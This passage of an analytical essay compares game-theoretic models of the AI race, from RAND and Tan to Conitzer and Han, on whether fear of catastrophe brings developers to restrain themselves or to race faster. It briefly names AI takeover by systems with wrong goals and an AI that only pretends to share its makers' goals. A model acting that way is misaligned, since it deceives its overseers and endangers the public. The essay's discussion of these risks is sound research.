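Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is one quarter. If both countries stay at the baseline, each expects 7. A country that accelerates alone gains 1.5 but loses *c*, so it expects 7.5 if *c* is 1, which makes accelerating worthwhile, and 6.5 if *c* is 2, which does not. But if its rival is accelerating and *c* is 2, a country expects 5 by accelerating and 3.5 by staying at the baseline. Accelerating remains better by 1.5 however large *c* is, because both countries lose *c* in full if even one accelerates.

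Restraint is therefore never the only equilibrium in the model. As with the tenants and their candles, greater fear only lowers how confident a country must be in its rival's restraint before holding back itself. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above 1.5/*c*, which is 75% when *c* is 2 and 10% when *c* is 15.

Repeating the game also makes cooperation easier. In another version, AGI may arrive in any round, and a country can respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently. If progress short of AGI is worth the same at either speed, countries can sustain cooperation when *c* exceeds 1.5 times the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. If that chance is 10%, *c* only has to exceed 0.15. Accelerating first gives a country a one-round head start, which seldom decides the race, and provokes permanent acceleration by the other.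 Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, and it requires each country to be able to detect what the other is doing.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a state could want a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of the superintelligence, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*. They set the chance that a racing winner loses control at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and ask how large *C* must be before a state would pause.

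For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds. Uncertainty here measures how loosely capability determines who wins.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty | *C* at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | *C* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause can be stable only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At ratios between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, where each would pause only if it expected a mutual pause. Above 8.9, each would pause regardless. Both thresholds fall when winning brings a smaller advantage. They also fall when there is more uncertainty, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by less.

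When one developer leads by a capability gap of 0.2, with the other settings as in the first row, it would win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6 both pause, and trust is no longer the obstacle because the leader would pause anyway. Inequality therefore raises the level of fear needed to make a joint pause possible, but lowers the level needed to make it the only stable outcome.

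These thresholds measure how bad a disaster would have to be, with its probability held fixed. If racing carried a 30% chance of losing control instead of 15%, the first row's thresholds would become 0.6 and 21. A mutual pause would be easier to sustain, but a disaster would have to be far worse before a state facing a racing rival held back. The second threshold rises because the model assumes that a racer gains more speed by accepting more risk. If a more dangerous technology offered no extra speed, a higher probability would lower both thresholds.

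"Pause" also has an unusual meaning here, because a state that pauses can still win. In the first row, a state that pauses while an equal rival races wins 18% of the time. It wins safely, which cuts the overall chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%, so a large enough *C* can justify pausing alone. Abraham and colleagues' model includes no such reduction, and in it pausing alone is never worthwhile.

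*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper and published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues only that a moratorium need not always be against a state's interest. It says current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they fear losing. It also acknowledges that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even if both sides wanted one.

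### Whether the loser survives

The main objection to all these models is that they assume losing is tolerable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind earns less but always earns something, and it can catch up if the leader slows down. Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff. In Roussel and colleagues' model, even a winner's advantage of 1 leaves the loser with zero, which is better than catastrophe. A developer that expected a rival's victory to destroy it would have much less reason to hold back.

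In the RAND example, if the losing country got −50 instead of 4, accelerating alone would be worth an extra 15 instead of 1.5, so the expected harm would have to be ten times higher before it was stable for both countries to keep to the baseline pace.

The modellers have different reasons for their assumption. Fudenberg and Koh have profit-seeking firms in mind, and companies often make money from inferior products. They chose the exponential profit formula for simplicity, but their result on the threat of future racing also holds for a wider class of profit functions, as long as profits stay positive. They think the model might apply to the United States and China, but don't argue this at length. Abraham and colleagues point out that a country can benefit from adopting AGI that another country built. Roussel and colleagues also expect benefits to spill over to the loser.

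*Against racing to AGI* makes the fullest case that the winner of the race would not dominate. If AI improves in many small steps, dominance may require a lead of many steps, and a rival only slightly behind could still defend itself. Catching up tends to be cheaper than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its system on the leader's outputs. Well-resourced states can probably steal a leading model. A state that saw itself falling hopelessly behind could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

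The paper treats the matter as open because AI that rapidly improves its own algorithms might still produce a decisive lead. Its arguments also support these models unevenly. If rivals can imitate the winner cheaply, a loser could plausibly keep earning money, but a loser that stays in the contest through theft or bombing could start a war. The assumption is therefore easier to accept for companies competing over customers than for states that fear subjugation. On Roussel and colleagues' scale, a state that considered defeat as bad as catastrophe would have a *W* of 1 and a *C* of 0. Two evenly matched states with these values would both race under the table's settings.

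## Why higher risk might leave the race unchanged or speed it up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model includes a separate variable, called enmity, for how much teams dread a rival's victory.

### Trading safety for speed

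Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

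Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, because success is worth *e* more to a team when it is its own, and success comes with probability *s*. The cut therefore brings a gain of *se*ε/μ. It also costs ε/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and would now be more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

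*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams choose full safety if μ is at least *en*.

When μ and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety and five choose 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach such levels step by step, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. They also found that teams can take more risk when they know more about capabilities.

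Armstrong and colleagues vary enmity, the number of teams, μ and what the teams know, but they do not vary perceived danger directly. In their model, the teams' choices determine the probability of disaster, and the payoff from disaster is fixed at zero. Greater fear can therefore be represented only as a change in one of the quantities they vary, and its effect depends on which one.

If developers come to think that a disaster would be worse, enmity falls, because it measures how bad a rival's victory is relative to a disaster. An enmity of 0.4, for example, means that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0 and a disaster −*D*. Enmity is then 1/(1 + *D*). As *D* rises from 0 to 4, enmity drops from 1 to 0.2, and five teams go from a safety level of 0.2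 to full safety.

The model predicts that developers will be more cautious if they think a disaster would be worse, but less cautious if they learn that safety is harder to achieve than they had thought. Bova and colleagues interpret μ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so learning this lowers μ. Differences in capability then matter less, and a cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins. When μ falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams with an enmity of 1 lower their safety from 0.5 to 0.25.

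Nobody can pause in this model, because some team always builds the AI. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait until they understand a technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble on an advantage. The paper also finds that making the riskiest technologies safer can partly or wholly backfire, because states that had been held back by the danger become more willing to use them.

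### Why the size of a shared disaster can drop out

Tan's model is about a narrower decision: whether to deploy a system now or let a rival deploy first. The system is worth *V* if it is safe, which it is with probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. The loser of the race gets a share *S* of the value. If the system is unsafe, each player loses *D*. In Tan's notation, the leader's payoff is

*L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

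and the follower's is

*F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both. When a player compares leading with following, it subtracts one payoff from the other and the loss cancels, leaving (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. Deploying first is therefore better than following whenever

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

Suppose *I* is 10, the loser gets nothing and the system is 80% likely to be safe. The deployment threshold is then 12.5 whatever *D* is, but the value at which the leader breaks even is 12.5 + 0.25*D*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a player whose system falls within it will deploy despite expecting a loss.

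If *D* is 100, for example, the leader needs a system worth 37.5 to break even. With a system worth 20, it expects −14 from deploying and −20 from letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. If *D* were zero, it would expect 6 from deploying the same system and 0 from letting its rival deploy. In both cases, the leader does better by 6 if it deploys first.

A costlier catastrophe thus makes racing worse for the racers but does not make them race faster. Tan finds that the suicide region widens as *D* grows. It widens because the break-even value rises while the value that triggers deployment stays at 12.5, so the widening does not mean that fear accelerates deployment.

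Although the cost of disaster cancels out, its probability still affects the decision to deploy. The winner collects the prize only if the system is safe, so a lower π makes winning less attractive. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the deployment threshold rises from 12.5 to 20. In Tan's model, developers who think disaster is more likely therefore wait for a more valuable system before they deploy. They may still deploy far too early, because when *D* is 100, the same fall in π raises the break-even value from 37.5 to 120.

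This complicates Tan's prediction about warning shots (serious but survivable AI disasters). Tan expects them to do little to slow the race, because players would raise their estimate of *D*, which cancels. But an accident could also convince both players that their systems fail more often than they had believed, which would lower π and raise the threshold.

The loss also has to fall on the follower as heavily as on the leader. If the deployer lost an extra 25 from an unsafe deployment and its rival did not, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 18.75. Tan proposes using liability rules to create such a private loss. Tan leaves for later work the case where one player has more to lose from a catastrophe than the other, but the loss still cancels there because each player compares leading with following using its own *D*.

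In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms also race towards something with a negative expected value, but for a different reason. They divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed.

### When a developer thinks itself safer than its rival

A costlier disaster does speed up deployment if a developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan writes π_self for the probability that the developer's own system is safe and π_rival for the probability that the rival's is. The losses from leading and following are no longer equal, and if the loser gets nothing, the advantage of going first becomes

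*L* − *F* = π_self*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is what the developer gains by keeping a more dangerous system from being deployed first. It grows with *D*. If the developer thinks its own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.6 chance, the deployment threshold is 12.5 when *D* is zero, 6.25 when *D* is 25, and zero when *D* is 50. With a threshold of zero, the developer would be willing to deploy a worthless system, because it would lose 10 in deployment costs and 10 in expected damage, the same total as the 20 in expected damage it would face if its rival went first.

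The developers most afraid of catastrophe can therefore be the quickest to deploy, and Tan notes that several heads of AI companies have given similar justifications for taking part in the race. A warning shot would also speed up a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival. If *D* is 25 and an accident at the rival's laboratory lowers the developer's estimate of π_rival from 0.6 to 0.4, its threshold falls from 6.25 to zero.

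The same formula predicts that greater fear will restrain a developer that thinks its rival is safer. If it puts its own chance of safety at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.8, its threshold rises from 16.7 when *D* is zero to 33.3 when *D* is 50. If both developers agreed on which of them was safer, greater fear would speed up that one and slow the other, making a disaster less likely. But if each believes it is the safer one, greater fear speeds up both, even though at least one of them is wrong.

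A developer that hurries because it is safer than its rival can also lose that advantage by hurrying. Tan assumes that the probability of safety after a period τ of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Under this formula, a developer that would have reached a probability of 0.8 reaches only 0.6 if it cuts its research time by 43%, which makes it no safer than the rival it was trying to beat.

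### What if the rival would wait too?

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which greater destruction does deter a first strike. A state that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero. A strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike succeeds. With the same numbers as before, this threshold is 12.5 + 0.25*D*, the same as the break-even value in the AI race. The two cases differ only in what a player gets by waiting. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which presents the argument to general readers, describes the alternative to racing as guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty.

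But waiting leads to that outcome only if the rival deploys. If neither side deploys, there is no winner and no disaster, so it seems natural to value this case at zero. The next table adds this case to Tan's payoffs for a system worth 20. It assumes that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and the one that comes second pays no deployment cost.

| Cost of disaster *D* | Both try to deploy | Deploys alone | Waits while rival deploys | Both wait | Kind of game |
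|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 | Racing suits both |
| 20 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | −7 | −4 | −10 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 100 | −17 | −14 | −20 | 0 | Assurance game |

The game becomes an assurance game when *D* passes 30, just as a system worth 20 enters the suicide region. These happen together because the suicide region consists of the cases where deploying first brings a loss, and a player that expects a loss from deploying would rather wait if its rival waits. "Nobody deploys" is therefore also an equilibrium throughout the region. Deploying at a loss is rational only for a player that thinks its rival is likely enough to deploy.

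A larger *D* widens the suicide region but also makes it easier to escape because, as in the threshold games, players who fear catastrophe more need less trust in their rival to wait. When *D* is 50, a player should wait if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that its rival will. When *D* is 100, an 18% chance is enough.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by varying the probability of doom. It assumes that nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. A mutual pause is then an equilibrium if doom is likely enough that building superintelligence alone is a losing gamble. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

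Fear of losing doesn't change these figures, because nobody loses when both sides pause, but it does raise the amount of trust a pause requires. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to a safe rival is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71%. Hostility therefore makes each side less willing to risk pausing, but it doesn't rule out a mutual pause.

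Tan answers this kind of objection in a response to Abraham and colleagues, whose model also has an equilibrium in which both countries hold back. Tan argues that the countries in their model choose before the race has begun, whereas the real race is already under way, so each side should assume by default that its opponent will accelerate. A country that waits can then expect only defeat if its rival's system is safe, or catastrophe if it is not.

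If that is right, the conclusion follows, because no increase in *D* will persuade a player to wait when it is certain that its rival will deploy. But the payoffs alone don't justify that certainty. The rival faces the same payoffs and would also rather wait if it expected the other side to wait. A race that has already started is good evidence of what each side has expected so far, but weaker evidence of what they would do after both became more afraid, particularly if neither has deployed yet. Tan accepts that a leader with reliable proof that its rival could not deploy for a long time would go back to the break-even calculation, in which *D* matters.

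The cancellation also requires the rival to deploy immediately. Safety improves with research time in Tan's model, so a rival that deploys later would deploy a safer system. Suppose a developer could either deploy now, with π at 0.8, or wait for its rival to deploy when π reaches 0.9. Waiting would halve the expected damage. If the system were worth 20, the developer would do better to wait once *D* exceeded 60, even though it would be sure to lose the race.

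Of Tan's two mechanisms, the saviour premium, which comes from distrust of a rival's safety work, is the stronger reason to doubt that fear will bring restraint. A developer that thinks itself safer would still wait if it were sure that its rival would, because deploying a system worth 20 would leave it 4 worse off when *D* is 50. But if it puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, it should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to wait, compared with 43% when it considers both systems equally safe. At a *D* of 100, these thresholds are 48% and 18%. As *D* grows further, the threshold falls towards zero for a developer that considers both systems equally safe, but never below one third for one that thinks itself safer by this margin.

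### When doom makes the future count for less

Fear can also weaken restraint by making people less patient. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) starts from the familiar idea that people discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. If a person's yearly probability of dying is *m* and humanity's yearly probability of extinction is *M*, a purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's benefits by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). The two risks have the same effect because either would end that person's life.

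People who care about their descendants treat the risk of their own death differently from the risk of human extinction. If a family's births balance its deaths, someone will be there to enjoy next year's benefits even if a particular member is not. Individual mortality therefore drops out of the multiplier, which becomes 1 − *M*. Extinction would kill the descendants too, so fear of it makes even the most altruistic people less patient. Growiec and Prettner stress that the relevant *M* is the risk people perceive, whatever the actual risk.

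Suppose a safety project costs 1 today and brings a benefit of 1.5 in ten years. If *M* is 1% a year and people have no other reason to be impatient, that benefit is worth 1.36 today, so the project is worthwhile. If *M* is 5%, the benefit is worth only 0.90, which is less than the project costs.

Impatience also weakens agreements that rely on the threat of retaliation. Suppose a developer that breaks a pact gains 12 now but loses 1 in every later year because its rival stops cooperating. The later losses have a present value of 19 if *M* is 5%, so the developer keeps the pact, but only 9 if *M* is 10%, so it breaks the pact.

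The size of this effect depends on how impatient people already are. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33% a year, and an extra percentage point would hardly change that. Economists usually assume about 5% a year in models of whole economies, so an extra point would matter more there. Growiec and Prettner derive their result from theory and do not test whether people who come to fear extinction become less patient.

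Growiec and Prettner also allow one exception, which is important for AI. If people believe that a measure will reduce the risk of extinction, adopting it lowers *M* and makes them more patient again. Their example is a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities. The safety project above failed at an *M* of 5% because its benefit did not include a reduction in *M*.

Their formula shows how the two kinds of fear differ. If each year of survival is worth 1 and *M* stays constant, the future is worth 1/*M*. Suppose a pause would reduce the total risk by one percentage point a year. When that risk is 2%, the pause raises the value of the future from 50 to 100. When it is 10%, the pause raises the value only from 10 to about 11, so a person who thinks the world is in great danger for other reasons has much less to gain from it. Now suppose that AI development causes all of the risk above 1%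 and that a pause would remove it. At a total risk of 2%, the pause again adds 50. At 10%, it raises the value from 10 to 100, a gain of 90, so greater fear of AI strengthens the case for restraint.

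## Does one developer's restraint lower the danger?

The pause in Growiec and Prettner's last example is worth so much because it removes most of the risk. A pause by one developer among several might remove far less, or none. The hopeful and pessimistic predictions first differ on how much such a pause would reduce the risk.

Suppose that racing instead of holding back brings a developer an expected gain of ΔV and changes the probability of disaster by ΔP, and that a disaster would cost the developer *D*. Racing then pays when

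ΔV > *D* · ΔP.

This inequality synthesizes the models described so far and is not a result from any one of them. When ΔP is positive, racing makes disaster more likely, so a higher *D* is a reason not to race, and a large enough *D* outweighs any gain from racing. When ΔP is zero, *D* does not affect the decision. When ΔP is negative, racing makes disaster less likely, so a higher *D* is one more reason to race.

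A higher probability of disaster works through the other two terms. It lowers ΔV if a disaster would destroy the prize. It raises ΔP if the developer's own next system has become more dangerous. It can lower ΔP if the added risk comes from a rival's system that would otherwise come first.

ΔP also depends on what the rival does. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with two equal states, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises the chance of disaster from zero to 12.26%. If the rival is already racing, joining in raises it only from 12.26% to 15%. The gain from racing is similar in both cases, 0.195 and 0.243 on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Dividing each gain by its ΔP gives the model's thresholds for pausing, which are 1.6 when the rival pauses and 8.9 when it races.

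The next table gives ΔP for several of the earlier models.

| Model | ΔP if all rivals hold back | ΔP if a rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold game in which everyone must hold back | *r* | 0 |
| Abraham and colleagues | positive | 0 |
| Fudenberg and Koh, two firms exactly level | positive | 0 |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Tan, both systems 80% safe | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tan, own system 80% safe, rival's 60% | 0.2 | −0.2 |

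The models agree that racing adds danger when everyone else is holding back, but they differ on its effect when somebody else is racing anyway. Tan's cancellation result corresponds to the zero in the table's fifth row, and the premium for going first comes from the negative number below it. Both assume a rival that is sure to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms' reason to pace themselves comes from situations where one firm is ahead, which the table doesn't cover.

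### What a second racer adds

Conitzer wrote his analysis after an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where people disagreed about whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. The answer depends on how much damage a second project adds. At his two extremes, it adds either its full damage *r* or none. The table shows one developer's payoffs at the values Conitzer chose, with the gain from racing still set at 1.

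| *r* | Damage from a second project | Both race | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both hold back | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Adds in full | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Racing suits both |
| 3/4 | Adds in full | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | Adds in full | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Restraint pays regardless |
| 3/2 | Adds nothing | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Assurance game |

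When damages add up, racing adds *r* to the damage a developer suffers, whatever the other one does. In the third row, it gets −2 by joining a race and −3/2 by staying out, so it stays out without needing trust or a treaty, even if it is certain that its rival will race.

The last row keeps the same *r* but assumes that a second project adds no damage, which makes racing an equilibrium again. A developer facing a racing rival now gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by staying out. Conitzer remarks that most people at the event would put *r* much higher than 3/2. An *r* that high would make a developer hold back if damages add up, but if they don't, no value of *r* would make it hold back against a rival it is sure will race.

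A second project may add no danger if both projects depend on the same unknown fact. In Conitzer's example, recursive self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. If each project has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance with both running is then still 20%. If the two chances are independent, as they might be for accidents with different causes, it rises to 36%.

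Independence has a further consequence when a disaster also wipes out the winnings. Let each project bring its owner a gain of *v*, provided no disaster occurs, and let each cause a disaster with probability *p*. A developer that races alone expects *v*(1−*p*) − *Dp*. If the rival is racing too, joining in changes the developer's payoff by

*v*(1−*p*)² − *Dp*(1−*p*),

which is the same expression multiplied by 1−*p*. It has the same sign, so the rival's choice makes no difference to the decision. The developer's own choice matters only if the rival's project has not already caused a disaster, and in that event the developer faces the same gamble as if it were alone. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, it should hold back whenever *p* exceeds 10%, whatever anyone else does.

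If a single shared cause would make all the systems fail together, joining the race adds an expected benefit of *v*(1−*p*) and no extra danger, so it is worthwhile at every *p* below 1. Two developers could therefore agree on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, yet choose differently because one thinks their systems would fail for separate reasons and the other thinks they would fail together.

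### When only the unsafe developer suffers

Restraint is most likely to work when an unsafe developer bears the whole risk itself. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind. Safe developers take precautions, which reduce their earnings, and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed *s*. Each developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a setback that takes everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and a third type starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. As in the other evolutionary models, behaviour that earns more spreads by imitation.

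In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. Two safe developers share it, while an unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes all of it. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they reach it *s* times sooner, so if they avoid a setback they earn *s* times as much per round as two safe developers. The payoffs below assume that *s* is 1.5 and that the prize per round of a safe race is 1.

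| Probability of setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | Unsafe behaviour, and both gain from it |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | Unsafe behaviour, though both would earn more if safe |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 | Safe behaviour |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% here. Safe behaviour is favoured to spread only when it earns more than unsafe behaviour against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these limits the dilemma zone, where developers drift into unsafe behaviour that leaves them all worse off. With five teams instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one team is unsafe and wins.

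Even the last row is an assurance game. A developer facing an unsafe rival gets 0.075 if it is also unsafe and nothing if it is safe, because a safe developer would lose the race. Safe behaviour still spreads in that row because it does much better against other safe developers.

In a long race, the prize is remote and current earnings matter more. Suppose developers compete for a market worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and nobody detects unsafe behaviour. Developers who start safe and then copy their rival have the advantage once *p* exceeds 25%, although developers as a group would earn more by being unsafe until *p* reaches 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else, so the advice doesn't apply to a catastrophe.

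In another version of the model, an unsafe developer's disaster also takes its safe rival's earnings. In the long race, the copying developers then have the advantage only when the risk is above 50%, rather than 25%, because a safe developer no longer keeps its earnings when its rival loses them.

In the short race, sharing the setback changes neither limit. This result follows from how loss is defined in the model, so it is not necessarily good news for restraint under shared risk. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing more to lose in a disaster.

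A real catastrophe could cost a developer far more than its winnings. Suppose that, in the 60% row, a disaster also costs *D*. If the loss is private, being unsafe is worth 0.6 − 0.6*D* against a safe rival and 0.3 − 0.6*D* against an unsafe one. Once *D* exceeds 0.5, safety is the better choice in both cases. If the loss is shared and a second unsafe developer adds no danger, a developer facing an unsafe rival expects to lose 0.6*D* whatever it does. Being unsafe is better by 0.3, however large *D* is.

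When risk is private, each developer controls its own chance of a setback, so ΔP stays at *p* whatever the rival does, but a racing rival can reduce ΔP to zero when the risk is shared. AI companies do face some private risks, such as lawsuits and lost customers. The private version of the model is a fair guide to setbacks of that size, but a weaker guide to the disasters that worry Amodei and Hassabis.

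### Whose systems set the danger

For shared disasters, the size of ΔP depends heavily on how the risks from different developers combine. In this invented example, three developers, listed from the most to the least advanced, have systems that would cause a disaster with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20%. The table gives the total danger when all three race and when one of them stops.

| What sets the danger | All race | First (5%) stops | Second (10%) stops | Third (20%) stops |
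|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced developer's system | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Every developer's systems, independently | 31.6% | 28% | 24% | 14.5% |
| The least careful developer's system | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

If only the most advanced system matters, the careful leader increases the danger by stopping, because a less careful developer takes its place. If each system adds its own danger, stopping lowers the total by 3.6 points. If the least careful developer sets the danger, the leader's restraint has no effect. A leader that came to see disaster as worse would therefore race harder in the first case, hold back more in the second and not change its behavior in the third. Restraint by the least careful developer helps in two of the three cases, and helps most in the second.

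In several models, including Fudenberg and Koh's and Armstrong and colleagues', the danger comes only from the leader. This assumption would be realistic if the first very powerful system could stop all later ones, or if danger rose so steeply with capability that only the most capable systems mattered. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption but acknowledge that a state that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence, which would change both the odds of disaster and the states' choices. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no direct evidence on whether its owner could or would stop others from building one.

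The limited evidence from current systems suggests that worrying capabilities do not stay with one company. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. It had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. A pause by either company would have left the other's system in place. However, these requests don't show whether a second company's system adds to the total danger or only duplicates the danger from the first.

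*Against racing to AGI* gives the strongest argument that each developer adds its own danger. It lists five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, smaller disruptions that build up until society breaks down, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Each scenario rests on different assumptions, so ruling out one does little to rule out the others. These catastrophes could also occur at many stages, including long after the first AGI, so later developers would have many chances to cause one that the first developer avoided.

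Experts also see many dangers rather than one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something equally grave, a much lower bar than extinction. However, these judgments cover the whole industry, and a list of separate risks doesn't show that the risks from two companies would be separate.

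They might well fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines when safety techniques stop working, such as after a sudden jump in capability or when an AI only pretends to share its makers' goals. Many different techniques share some of these weaknesses, so combining them protects less than it seems to. The paper covers techniques rather than companies, but companies that rely on similar techniques would inherit the same weaknesses. A second developer would then add less risk than the calculation for independent failures suggests, and the situation would move towards Conitzer's last row.

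The least careful developer matters most where people can choose which system to exploit. Someone who wants help with a weapon will try the model with the weakest safeguards, so stronger safeguards on other models do little to stop them. Companies seem to differ in how careful they are. Anthropic scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic led in five of the six areas.

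But both accounts also describe an industry that does badly on existential threats, so getting the best grade doesn't prove that a company's systems are safe. The index grades what companies do and publish, and nobody has shown how those grades relate to the probability of disaster. Also, a careless company can determine the overall danger only if its systems are capable enough to cause a disaster.

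Whether one developer's restraint lowers the danger probably depends on the kind of danger. Misuse depends heavily on the capable system with the weakest safeguards. The risk of accidents during development probably adds up across companies, at least in part. A takeover by the first superintelligence would depend on the leading developer, and this is where a careful developer has the most reason to think its own restraint would backfire. Developers who are equally afraid, but of different disasters, may therefore reach opposite conclusions about restraint.

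None of these sources estimates how much one company's pause would reduce the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three companies, uses figures for a joint slowdown from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% under a regime that requires safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe). If the probability at full speed is instead 25%, a regime that cuts the accumulated hazard in the same proportion lowers it to 10%. Joint restraint thus removes 35 percentage points of risk when the danger is higher and 15 when it is lower. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and each company acting alone might achieve a third of that reduction or almost none of it.

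A developer can also have a weak reason to hold back even when its restraint lowers the danger. According to the expert survey, a company that slows down bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the safety benefit goes to society at large. In this case ΔP is positive, but the *D* in the company's own calculation is only its share of the damage. Making companies liable for more of the damage would help.

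### If restraint changes what the rival does

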